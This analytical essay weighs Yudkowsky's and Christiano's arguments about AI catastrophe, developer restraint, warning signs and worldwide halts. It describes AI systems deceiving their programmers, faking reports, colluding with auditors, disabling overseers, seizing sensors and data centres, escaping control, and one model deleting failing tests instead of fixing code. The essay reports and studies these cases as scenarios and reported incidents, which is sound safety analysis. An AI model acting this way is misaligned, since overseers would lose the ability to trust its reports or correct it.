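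Cotra assumed that companies race ahead and asked what would follow. Yudkowsky instead argues that dangerous systems will run whether or not the leading companies race, so a pause at one of them does little to weaken his case. His argument does depend on the number of capable developers continuing to grow, and on nothing stopping all of them. His figures for that growth are rough, and elsewhere in the list he gives the other developers six months, a year or three years to catch up. Those differences hardly affect his conclusion, but it would matter a great deal if advanced AI continued to need facilities that only a handful of organisations could afford. A few leaders could then hold back for much longer, and governments would have far fewer sites to watch.

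### Pivotal acts

If other developers will eventually build a lethal system, a careful developer that builds powerful AI first must do more than behave well. In item 6, Yudkowsky says it must perform a pivotal act, a single large action, done with that AI, that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world. He says he does not advocate this, and chose it because it slightly overstates the power a real pivotal act would need. He adds that every pivotal act he knows of is too extreme for respectable discussion.

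In item 7, Yudkowsky claims that no weak pivotal act exists. He argues that an AI weak enough to be harmless whatever its aims can't impose a result on organisations about as capable as its owners, and that if its owners could do so without it, they could start today. His example of the gentler plans many people hope for is using GPT-4, then a forthcoming language model from OpenAI, to improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thinks this might be pleasant but would not stop a rival laboratory six months later.

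A pivotal act therefore needs a system that could kill everyone and must be designed not to. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its engineers actively maintain the conditions that prevent a meltdown. The developer can't practice an act such as burning all GPUs by failing at it a thousand times, because people would notice. The developer also can't check the plan line by line, because an AI whose plans people could fully understand would be much weaker than humans in that field.

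The most careful developer therefore has to run the most dangerous kind of system. It must either make the first critical try itself, under time pressure, or refuse and leave someone else to run such a system later. Karnofsky's Magma faced a milder version of this choice because Karnofsky allowed it to protect the world gradually, for example by monitoring other projects and repairing security flaws. Yudkowsky would say these measures are either too weak to stop a determined competitor or too powerful to be safe.

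The claim that no weak pivotal act exists is one of the less secure parts of the list. Yudkowsky supports it with a general argument about power and by noting that nobody in his community had found such an act. Their failure to find one is some evidence, but few people were searching, and they were looking for something that one project could do alone. A government can impose results on private companies without any AI, which is how the exception in item 4 later became important.

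### Problems that appear late

In items 12 to 15, Yudkowsky explains why he expects developers to fail if they try to find and fix every fault in weaker systems before the first critical try. He argues that greater intelligence gives a system new options, so a fault may be absent at safe levels of intelligence, or may return after an early fix seemed to remove it.

In item 13 he considers one such fault, a system that behaves well to deceive its programmers. Nobody knows how early this fault will appear compared with the others, so he guesses that it comes about halfway through. If there were twenty serious alignment problems, about ten would appear only after systems had begun deceiving their programmers. A developer could respond very well to the first ten and still know nothing about the rest.

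Researchers can try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if they predicted every problem, produced each one in a realistic form, and found solutions that still worked when the problems arose outside the laboratory, but he thinks they are unlikely to do all three. Some problems may have no realistic early form. A system that can't overpower its makers never faces a real choice about whether to do so, and a staged choice may teach it only to behave well when the choice is staged.

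Item 15 adds that if a system's abilities jump, several of these problems may arise almost together. Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution, which he calls the only known case in which an outside process of selection produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, and for most of human history people's desires served that end well enough. Then, very late, technology advanced in a short burst and people invented contraception. One case is limited evidence, and AI developers can stop training to inspect a system, as Kraus points out, whereas nobody was supervising evolution.

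OpenAI's experiment on penalising a model's written reasoning fits Yudkowsky's warning in item 27 that training against a detector of bad thoughts will partly produce thoughts that are harder to detect. But the cheating model was far too weak to be dangerous, so this serious problem also appeared early enough for people to study it and publish a warning.

### Smoke without an alarm

Even an early and visible problem helps only if people act on it. Yudkowsky doubted that they would, and had explained why in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended.

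The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Five of the eight groups of three didn't react or report the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, a student who was alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students knew there might be a fire and were afraid of looking foolish. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

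Yudkowsky predicted that AI would show many signs of progress but give no clear warning, because people could dispute what each achievement meant. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Experts would not settle the matter, because even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. In a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, the forecast for AI that could do all human work was 121 years when the question mentioned occupations and 44 years when it mentioned tasks.

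Yudkowsky also doubted that a shock would make people wise. He imagined a country that protected its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords. A country competent enough to respond well when thieves stole a hundred million of those passwords would not have used them. He called this the law of continued failure. The COVID-19 pandemic gives it some support. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post on LessWrong, the pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and societies have still not bought the protection they could afford against another. The post adds that crises do make new policies possible, usually ones that are already prepared and look easy.

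The essay is mostly about signs that AGI is near, not signs that a particular system is dangerous. An AI system stealing money or breaking into a hospital's computers is a more concrete sign than one winning at chess, and might move people who ignore forecasts. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, US Congress members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to deal with models that escape their guardrails. A day earlier, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had reportedly told American diplomats to play down talk of a kill switch. Zvi Mowshowitz covered both events in *AI #179 Part 2*, subtitled "Hearing The Fire Alarm".

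Yudkowsky said general agreement would never come, and it plainly had not. But one Democrat and one Republican had acted without it, and a legislature needs only a majority to pass a law. The essay explains well why people in a group may fail to act on a warning sign, but it is less convincing about institutions that give some of those people the authority to make the whole group act.

### If progress is slow

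One early reader of the list replied that many researchers, unlike Yudkowsky, expect gradual progress, with no project far ahead of the others, a lot of early evidence of misalignment and, if alignment is hard, many smaller disasters before any system could destroy the world. In that case nobody needs a single pivotal act, because many ordinary steps can achieve the same result. Careful projects keep a lead over careless ones, people and AI systems catch failures early, and good practice spreads.

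This reply weakens items 6 and 7 the most. It also weakens items 12 to 15, because slow progress gives problems time to appear. It affects item 4 less, because knowledge and chips keep spreading whatever the pace of progress, though a slower spread gives governments more time to respond. In his written reply to the list, Paul Christiano accepted that there would be a first critical try, but denied that developers could learn nothing from the failures before it.

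Yudkowsky does not think gradual progress removes the problem. In a 2025 discussion he asked readers to imagine raising a dragon in a city. Experience with the baby dragon is useful, but one day the dragon will be able to burn the city down, and its owners will have to rely on what they learned before it could. In his view, it makes no difference whether the dragon grows up in a day or in ten years. He supposed that two dozen things change between the safe stage and the deadly one. If careful observers notice early forms of twelve and clever ones foresee another six, that leaves six that nobody prepared for.

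Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, agreed that the two stages differ, but answered that this alone does not show that safety methods will fail. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. He argued that anyone predicting failure has to say which change matters and why. He thought the frightening case was an AI working against its developers, because it would behave well until it was strong enough to win. If the AI was not working against them, he saw no particular reason for safety methods to fail once takeover became possible.

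The argument again depends on whether training produces a system that waits for a chance to take over, the question that divided Cotra's readers. If it does, slow progress gives developers years of misleadingly reassuring results. Otherwise, those years are very valuable. One participant in the discussion thought that about three years with AI systems of roughly human ability, before anything much stronger arrived, would make takeover about a third as likely.

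In a second answer, Yudkowsky pointed out that Claude Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was already deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code, and asked where the worldwide halt was that should follow. Shlegeris replied that he had been discussing whether the dragon argument was valid, and had made no prediction about a halt. The two points are compatible, since gradual progress provides more warnings but somebody still has to stop when they appear. But it would be odd to expect a halt over a coding assistant's cheating, so its absence is weak evidence of how people would respond to a disaster.

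Jeffrey Ladish, who worked at Anthropic when he wrote *Comment on Eliezer Yudkowky's AGI Ruin*, put more trust in one developer's caution. He agreed that the danger was extreme and thought Yudkowsky was useful as a "redteamer", someone who looks for the ways a plan will fail. But he thought Yudkowsky and MIRI were too quick to dismiss every idea, because researchers also have to produce many strategies and test which ones hold up. Ladish did not know whether Anthropic's methods would succeed, but he expected the company to test them extremely carefully and abandon any that did not prove robust.

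Ladish is right that the list can't show that every strategy will fail, and Yudkowsky himself says that simple solutions probably exist. A laboratory that discards bad methods is more likely to find a good one. But after abandoning a method, it is still in the same position as DeepMind in item 26, aware of the danger while others carry on. Its caution saves everyone only if it finds a working method before the deadline and the others adopt it. The caution may also not last, as in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

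### The exception becomes the proposal

According to item 4, refusal by powerful actors would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely, everywhere in the world. Yudkowsky mentioned such a halt in passing in 2022, to show how little voluntary restraint could do, but within a year he was calling for one.

In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky replied in Time magazine that six months would not be enough. He wrote that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of the day, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. This estimate helps explain why he thinks one developer's restraint would help so little, since a two-year delay would provide only a fifteenth of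 the time needed if the work took thirty years.

Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a system. They would keep lowering the limit as better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. For example, if the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, the limit would have to fall to about 3% of its original level within five years. He also argued that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, and should treat preventing AI extinction as more important than preventing nuclear war.

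One commenter on the article doubted that a long halt would achieve its purpose, arguing that engineers learn from failures and that researchers with no large systems to study would gain almost nothing from thirty extra years. The commenter added that if advanced AI could have cured ageing, billions of people would die because of the delay. Another replied that the time would also be used to develop testing rules, government monitoring and public understanding, which nobody had yet worked out. The objection about learning from failures is awkward for Yudkowsky, since he also believes that the problems of powerful systems do not show up in weak ones. A halt would postpone the first critical try, but nobody would learn how to survive it from the halt alone.

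Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the full case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They propose a treaty requiring governments to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. They do not exempt careful companies. According to The Decoder's article *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest of the industry and that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better. "None of this makes a difference," he said, adding that the law should treat all the companies alike.

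In his review of the book, Kraus objects that it sometimes assumes society will "sleepwalk into superintelligence". Much of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, whose makers do no real safety testing. Sable starts a years-long plague, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds this implausible because he expects job losses, deepfake scams and perhaps bioterrorism to alarm the public well before then, which he thinks could lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online supplement that humanity is not good at responding to shocks, a claim that Kraus says would need a book of its own. He also sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first that could kill everyone. Without one, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

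Kraus's complaint about Sable's makers applies to the story more than to the argument behind it. In Yudkowsky's 2022 list, the outcome is the same even if a laboratory tests its system, finds the danger and stops. The complaint about shocks is harder to answer, because the treaty would require governments to respond to danger on a scale with few precedents. If people are as bad at this as the fire alarm essay suggests, they are unlikely to agree to the treaty, and if they can agree to it, they may also be capable of the less drastic measures Kraus has in mind. Yudkowsky's position is consistent only in the sense that he wants people to act on the arguments now, without waiting for a disaster.

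Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. That estimate leaves almost no chance that governments will successfully halt AI development. Yudkowsky's list gives strong reasons to doubt that scattered, voluntary restraint will be enough, but much weaker reasons to think that states could never impose restraint on everyone. In item 4, he concedes that imposing it on everyone would work.

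Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026, opens by observing that every law ultimately rests on the threat of force. Others also proposed limits on all developers that year, though not always a halt. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 scenario of AI disaster, proposed slowing research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it. Around September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence outright, and Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* that it no longer seemed so crazy to imagine such a law passing. An American ban would stop every developer under American law at once, which no single company can do. But developers elsewhere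 could continue, so by Yudkowsky's argument the ban would only postpone the deadline unless other countries did the same.

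## Christiano's slower stories: developers who respond and still lose control

Paul Christiano expected a slower failure than the one in Yudkowsky's account, where humanity dies because some developer eventually runs one lethal system. In Christiano's stories, people hand AI systems more and more of the world's work, find and repair faults in those systems, and still lose control. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Cotra's Magma extends. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He mostly writes about intent alignment, meaning whether a system is trying to do what its operators want.

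### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes two failures that he expects to happen together. In the first, which he calls "going out with a whimper", society drifts away from what people want. In the second, "going out with a bang", automated systems break down suddenly. He finds both more realistic than the stereotype of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

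The drift begins because some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good. Police can count reported crimes more easily than they can tell how much crime they prevented. Machine learning searches through a huge number of actions for those that score well, so Christiano expects it to serve measurable goals far better than the others.

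In Christiano's story, people give AI systems proxies, which are measurable substitutes for what they really want. Profit might stand in for a company's value to its customers, and a low number of complaints for good policing. As the systems get better at improving these numbers, the numbers become worse measures of what people want. The company makes its profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. The police suppress complaints and hide their failures. Investors try to use their wealth to change the world, but their advisers only convince them that they are succeeding.

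For a while people cope by recognising each problem, choosing a better proxy and banning the worst abuses. Christiano thinks this stops working once society is too complex for human reasoning to follow. People then rely on machines to improve the proxies, but those machines also have to be given a measurable goal, so the original problem comes back in the systems meant to correct it.

This story has many warning signs, but none is conclusive. Much of the public vaguely feels that something has gone wrong and supports populist reform movements, which mostly aim at the wrong targets. Educated people disagree in good faith, because living standards are rising and the AI systems' behaviour looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some states "may really put on the brakes", but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that control is slipping away.

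### Systems that seek influence

The sudden breakdown has a different cause. Training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps those that perform well. Some of these may come from systems that act to expand their own influence. Such a system would perform well because good work would bring it more work, money and trust.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. But a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence, much as Wheaton later argued. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

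In Christiano's account, people do get warning shots. An automated company runs off with its customers' money, and a law enforcement system caught misbehaving seizes resources and tries to stop anyone from switching it off. Christiano expects most people to understand roughly what is happening. But nobody can say how large the overall danger is, and protection is expensive, so society may wait for a clear warning shot before doing much. He adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". In that case, developers who stop small failures also prevent the larger ones that might have persuaded everyone to do more.

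Eventually the economy depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. A system that had behaved well to gain influence now has less reason to continue, since it can keep whatever it gains in the collapse. Christiano expects the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, which puts others in conditions they never met in training, and those fail too. People might also lose control without a visible collapse. Generals might issue an order, find that nothing happens, and then find that their emergency response depends on the same automated systems.

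One reader doubted that the most influential systems would want a collapse, since they would have the most to lose, and thought they might police one another instead. He compared it to every world leader launching a coup on the same day, which is possible but not therefore likely. Another reader answered that something similar had happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. The first reader still thought that acting together would be difficult for AI systems about as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

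Christiano wrote in the comments that in his median outcome people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he was not predicting either failure. He also said he was picturing the most probable ways for people to try and fail, not a world in which "no one does anything to try to make their AI safe". He assumed a real effort and asked how it might still fall short, whereas Cotra later assumed only basic precautions.

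### Four failures and four repairs

In 2021 he wrote a more detailed version, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. At the start, AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, choose investments, design robots and help the American military decide which drones to buy. Investors are making a lot of money and everything more or less makes sense. Then the work becomes too complicated for people to check. They can't tell whether a factory design is good by looking at it, so they judge by results, such as whether the products sell, their savings grow and American cities survive the war games, but several of these results turn out to be false.

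| What goes wrong | What people do about it |
|---|---|
| A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money | Regulators shut the fund down, and people train advisers with a large penalty for any gain that later proves fraudulent |
| A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter, with no revenue behind it | People train on the corrected figures, add a penalty, and audit the auditors |
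| In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that all seems well | The military checks the city by satellite and other independent means |
| Drones that nobody can trace start to steal, kidnap and extort | Cities install automated defences, and new rules, cameras and records make somebody answerable for each attack |

All four repairs work. The advisers stop committing frauds that someone will eventually discover, and the drone attacks are never as terrible as people feared, because everyone tries hard to prevent them. Companies no longer release carelessly trained systems, since they know such a system would immediately betray its owner for a better score. Governments sign treaties against the worst uses. An observer living through these years would probably say people were responding well to the warnings, whereas Carlsmith worried that they would respond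 inadequately.

After the repairs, a system's score still depends on how things look. It used to score well if things looked good that week, and now it scores well if nothing looks bad in any record that people will ever check. As long as people can check nearly everything, the system has to do honest work to achieve this. But, like Cotra's Alex, it will deceive people if it finds a way to do so permanently.

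In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano imagined an employer who reviews an AI worker every week and finds that it has faked some numbers. The employer starts to penalise anything that looks suspicious within a month of being done, and the faking stops. Filan asked why anyone would choose a remedy that so predictably leaves the larger danger in place, and Christiano replied that the choice might not look foolish. Suppose the worker cares only about its reviews over the next five years. It has never done anything terrible, and anything terrible it might do would seem likely to come to light within that time. Lengthening the review period has fixed every problem so far, and any problem that remains is slower or more elaborate than anything people have seen. Cotra described the same difficulty when she considered revising Alex's old rewards.

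### Warnings that nobody can use

In the 2021 story, people also train AI watchdogs to explain what people should be afraid of. For a time the watchdogs point out real dangers and people act on them. But a system trained to find frightening stories will always find some, and people gradually become unable to tell which are true. Suppose a watchdog raises a hundred alarms a month and one is real. The watchdog is extremely useful if experts can sort through the alarms in an afternoon. But if checking an alarm means closing a factory, people must either close a hundred factories to deal with one danger or ignore all the alarms.

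People try to investigate. Some AI auditors tell them there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Inspectors take a factory apart, follow a component along the supply chain, and still can't tell what it is for. They have to ask another AI system even to find out whether the factory makes weapons. Eventually everyone becomes numb to the warnings.

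In this story, people prevent the visible disasters that show up in forecasts, but miss one that leaves no trace in any report. AI systems plant security flaws in the sensors, seize data centres, replace the incoming data with readings that always look good, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Experts are not very surprised, because they had known for some time that they were relying on the machines' own reports but could not build better sensors without the machines.

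### Why nobody stops

For much of Christiano's story, people could still stop. They understand enough to scrap the new factories, or to leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. Many are frightened, and Christiano compares their situation to riding a train that is already too fast to jump off and gets noticeably faster every month. They continue because stopping alone would mean "resigning yourself to military irrelevance". Their AI systems can show them good forecasts of what would happen if the United States stopped and China did not. Life is also improving, with beautiful new homes and excellent products, and it is hard to say what harm the machines are doing.

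Companies in this story hand over control gradually, without a single decision like Magma's to release Alex. A company might let AI write its orders, then check its accounts, then design the checks. Each step looks reasonable after the last, so a board that would have refused to hand over the whole company never has to vote on it. Christiano told Filan that people who want to take work back from AI may have nobody else who can do it, and that a hundred billion AI workers who disagree with the decision could prevent it.

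One reader asked why the frightened governments did not use AI negotiators to arrange an international halt until people understood the technology better. Christiano answered that he did not think this was infeasible, and that it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. So the refusal to stop depends on rivals failing to agree, and Christiano chose to write a story in which they fail. Yudkowsky's later exception for a complete worldwide halt also depends on whether rivals can agree.

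### How likely Christiano thought the story was

Christiano says at the start of the 2021 story that alignment is somewhat harder in it than he expects, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He puts the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of the three. Multiplying these figures wouldn't give the probability of the whole story, because the three are connected. For example, if alignment is harder, the outcome is likely to be worse.

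Christiano doubted that society would be "even this competent and unified" as it was in his story. He thought it likely that everything would become a mess much earlier, with people shouting at each other while AI systems committed widespread fraud and theft, until the means of correcting them broke down. The warnings in such a world would be much more obvious, but institutions would be much less able to act on them. Christiano did not work that story out, but raising it shows that he did not expect real developers and governments to do as well as the ones he had invented.

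He was also unsure how long the transition would take, guessing between 3 and 30 years to go from a world that is "kind of weird" to one that AI has changed beyond recognition, depending largely on where one starts counting. The story takes about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much faster transition would be much scarier, and a much slower one significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems.

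### Objections from Kokotajlo and Critch

Christiano called the story's outcome worse than he expected. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, because society in the story is so capable. Christiano explained that he expected people to make much more progress on alignment than they do in the story, because AI assistants could do a great deal of research in each calendar month, giving people a long "subjective" time to work on it.

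Kokotajlo thought society's competence was the least plausible part of the story. He also expected some developers to be far more careless than any Christiano described. Some might give an AI a little "ethics training", and others might just threaten to unplug it. Christiano said he imagined such developers in the story too, but that they supplied only a minority of the competitive pressure. The story therefore works with ordinary companies that make reasonable repairs, and does not need a reckless laboratory like the one that destroys the world in Yudkowsky's item 26.

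Kokotajlo also asked why the AI systems seemed to be on the same side. Christiano replied that they were not, since they compete all the time, for instance when McDonald's and Burger King use them to win each other's customers. But many of them would do well in a world where humans were deceived, so they all tend to bring that world about, whether or not they agree to. Another reader asked why an inspector AI would not earn a large reward by exposing the plan to capture the sensors. Christiano said that people would train systems to do this, and that it would work as long as humans could follow the explanation. The story therefore requires plans that look harmless to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. He said this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view.

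This is the story's weakest point, because people can often check an answer they could not have found, as when a detective explains a clue. If AI inspectors can break an incomprehensible plan into steps that people can check, the repairs keep working much longer. Christiano himself argued a year later that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field.

Andrew Critch, who had recently published a similar story about automated companies that together squeeze out humanity, asked which machines in Christiano's story were misaligned. Critch doubted that making each system do what its designers wanted would be enough to prevent catastrophe, because so many systems and institutions would affect one another. Christiano answered that all the machines were misaligned. Each one looked for plans that people would later judge to be good, and took actions, such as hiding a Ponzi scheme,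 that it could easily tell its owner would not want. Companies used them anyway because they were valuable and nobody knew how to build aligned systems that were as useful.

Christiano and Critch were partly arguing about what developers should do. On Christiano's view, a company that learned to build useful, aligned systems could offer the world a way to avoid catastrophe, but Critch thought such a company could still be part of an economy that nobody controls. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter thought neither story would be very plausible if people could either align their systems or coordinate well. Christiano agreed that intent alignment would not remove every danger from AI, though he thought it would prevent the one in Critch's story.

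### How much time there is to learn

Developers can learn from a warning only if they have time to understand it before a more dangerous system arrives. Takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from modest influence on the world to transforming it, largely determines how much time they have. Suppose developers need a year to discover that AI systems are committing a kind of fraud, work out the cause and retrain them. They could make three such repairs in a three-year transition, but wouldn't have time for even one if the transition took a month.

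Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles what people can produce and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that the gap was only about a month. To show why a rapid change was plausible, Christiano used a simple model that he called very unrealistic. It treats people and AI systems as interchangeable, with human output growing by a few percent a year and AI output doubling every year. If AI starts at a hundredth of human output, and human output grows by 3% a year, AI catches up after about seven years. Three years later, it produces about seven times as much as people do.

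Christiano also argued against a takeoff lasting weeks. If human researchers are doubling the productivity of AI systems every year, and the systems then become as good at this research as the people are, the effect is roughly like hiring a second research team of the same size. The next doubling might take six months instead of a year, but it would not take a week. By then AI would also be one of the world's most important industries, so people would have seen powerful systems at work for a year or more.

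This is a reason to expect experience before the danger peaks, but three years is a short time for a legislature or an international negotiation. Christiano's estimate assumes that AI research speeds up in step with the researchers' efforts, and he described himself as more of a hobbyist than an expert on such questions. He had already written in *What failure looks like* that with a fast enough takeoff he would expect something closer to the stereotype of AI catastrophe, with the same problems occurring inside one laboratory rather than across the world.

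### Learning from failures that do not force a solution

Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list of lethalities in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of confusing this with the claim that they can learn nothing beforehand. He thought they could reproduce alignment failures in small models, set standards for understanding a network's internal workings and try to meet them, and study open theoretical questions.

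Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky's item 13, which expected many problems to stay hidden once systems began deceiving their programmers. He replied that researchers can study deception itself in advance. Solving it would let them see the other problems and work on those, and if they failed, people would die even if there were no other problems. Hidden problems therefore add less to the danger than Yudkowsky's argument suggests.

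Christiano also doubted that a system could conceal its abilities until it was ready to strike, because developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, and training weeds out any system that holds back. He expected that before any AI could build microscopic machines, others would do something only slightly less impressive, so developers should get good warning of what their systems can do. They could still misjudge the systems' aims, which a system can hide even while showing all its abilities.

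Christiano was much less hopeful that developers would use what they learned. Engineers usually have to fix their methods after a failure. A bridge that collapses, for example, must be redesigned before anyone will use it. But a company can probably build a valuable AI product without solving alignment, so in Christiano's words "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late". Developers can learn from early failures, but they can also make a repair like those in the 2021 story and carry on while experts argue about which failures resemble the one to fear. He concluded that this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has much less effect on the scientific one.

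Christiano shared several of Yudkowsky's other fears. He agreed that there might be no fire alarm, and thought there would probably be no strong consensus about the danger until AI systems posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year. Even with a consensus, he saw a good chance that the world would respond in a "totally unproductive way". In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and COVID-19 had lowered his confidence. He called the idea that "we wouldn't let that happen" wishful thinking. Although his slower stories described a gradual loss of control, he also saw a good chance of an abrupt AI coup.

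Instead of a pivotal act, Christiano suggested smaller steps. Aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the resources and opportunities that a dangerous system would otherwise use to grow. He accepted that persuading governments not to build powerful AI would be very difficult, because they have often failed to cooperate even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. But he thought governments were still far more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chances implied.

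### Risk estimates and a dispute about racing

Christiano put the risk from failed alignment at about 10% in an interview that AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He stressed that this left out most of what people normally worry about with AI. In 2021 he told Filan that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure already includes the chance that people succeed, and he thought a complete failure would destroy nearly all of the future's value. It therefore corresponds to a chance of complete failure somewhat more than 10% to 20%, or to a larger chance of partial failures.

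In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, discussed what developers would do. Alfour said he was pessimistic because of "an AGI race to the bottom". Christiano asked whether Alfour expected companies to spend too little on alignment or to refuse to slow down when they needed to. He then gave his most specific forecasts from this period about developer restraint.

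Christiano expected alignment to take between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the danger looked. If the danger looked significant but subtle, he expected concern to delay development by three to six months. In his median bad scenario, people would manage a delay of one to two years, and a longer one would be hard for political and institutional reasons. Alfour expected only 1% to 5% of investment to go to alignment. He was more worried that the money would be wasted, because funders can't easily tell good alignment research from bad.

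They disagreed most about evidence. Christiano thought companies were carrying on in 2022 because existing systems posed an extremely small risk, which was true, and that they would behave differently when this changed. He described two findings that he thought would together convince DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Testers might show that AI had the means to take over by finding that a real system had a small but genuine chance of carrying out a coup. Researchers might also show that AI might have a motive, through an experiment in which a weak overseer corrects an AI whenever it cheats. The AI behaves well for most of its training, then disables the overseer once it is clever enough, without ever having made a failed attempt.

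Alfour replied that people would dismiss the experiment because it took place in a laboratory, and would insist that the system already in use was safe. He also expected a real system to wait until it was likely to win. Christiano agreed that failed takeover attempts were not very likely, though he expected some prominent failures that people would see as relevant. He mainly worried that researchers would demonstrate the danger, people would broadly accept it, and the world would move ahead after a short delay because nobody could fix the problem or measure it precisely. He also feared that a system would deceive its developers before any similar case had appeared in the laboratory.

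These figures put Christiano between Cotra's assumption and the hope that a clear warning would stop everyone. He expected developers to hold back somewhat, and a two-year delay would be a large sacrifice for a leading company. But it would make little difference if Yudkowsky was right about how long alignment work would take. Whether the restraint Christiano expected would be enough depends on how hard alignment is, which he said nobody yet knew.

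### From company commitments to slowing down

In 2023 Christiano promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in writing, in advance of any danger, to adopt stronger protections as its models become more capable and to pause if those protections are not ready. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* he wrote that even an early policy such as Anthropic's reduced risk meaningfully, by making protective measures urgent and a pause more likely. He did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation.

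Christiano estimated that a very good policy, carried out effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. He expected stronger signs of dangerous abilities to appear before any catastrophe, so a company that had decided its response in advance would either manage the danger or stop. He mainly worried about whether companies would adopt good policies and follow them. One reader called the tenfold figure "wild" because so much depends on how difficult alignment is. Anthropic's later decision to drop its pledge to pause supports his view that commitments a company can rewrite are no substitute for law.

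At that time Christiano was wary of a pause in the West alone. If companies stopped large training runs while factories kept making chips, developers could catch up very quickly when the pause ended, and some work might move to countries with weaker rules. A critic replied that hardly any country has weaker rules than the United States. Christiano also thought then that there was more time. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he put the chance of transformative AI arriving at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

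By September 2026 Christiano had become much more alarmed. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, and its safety committee. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026) reports that he said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people* quotes him as expecting people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment.

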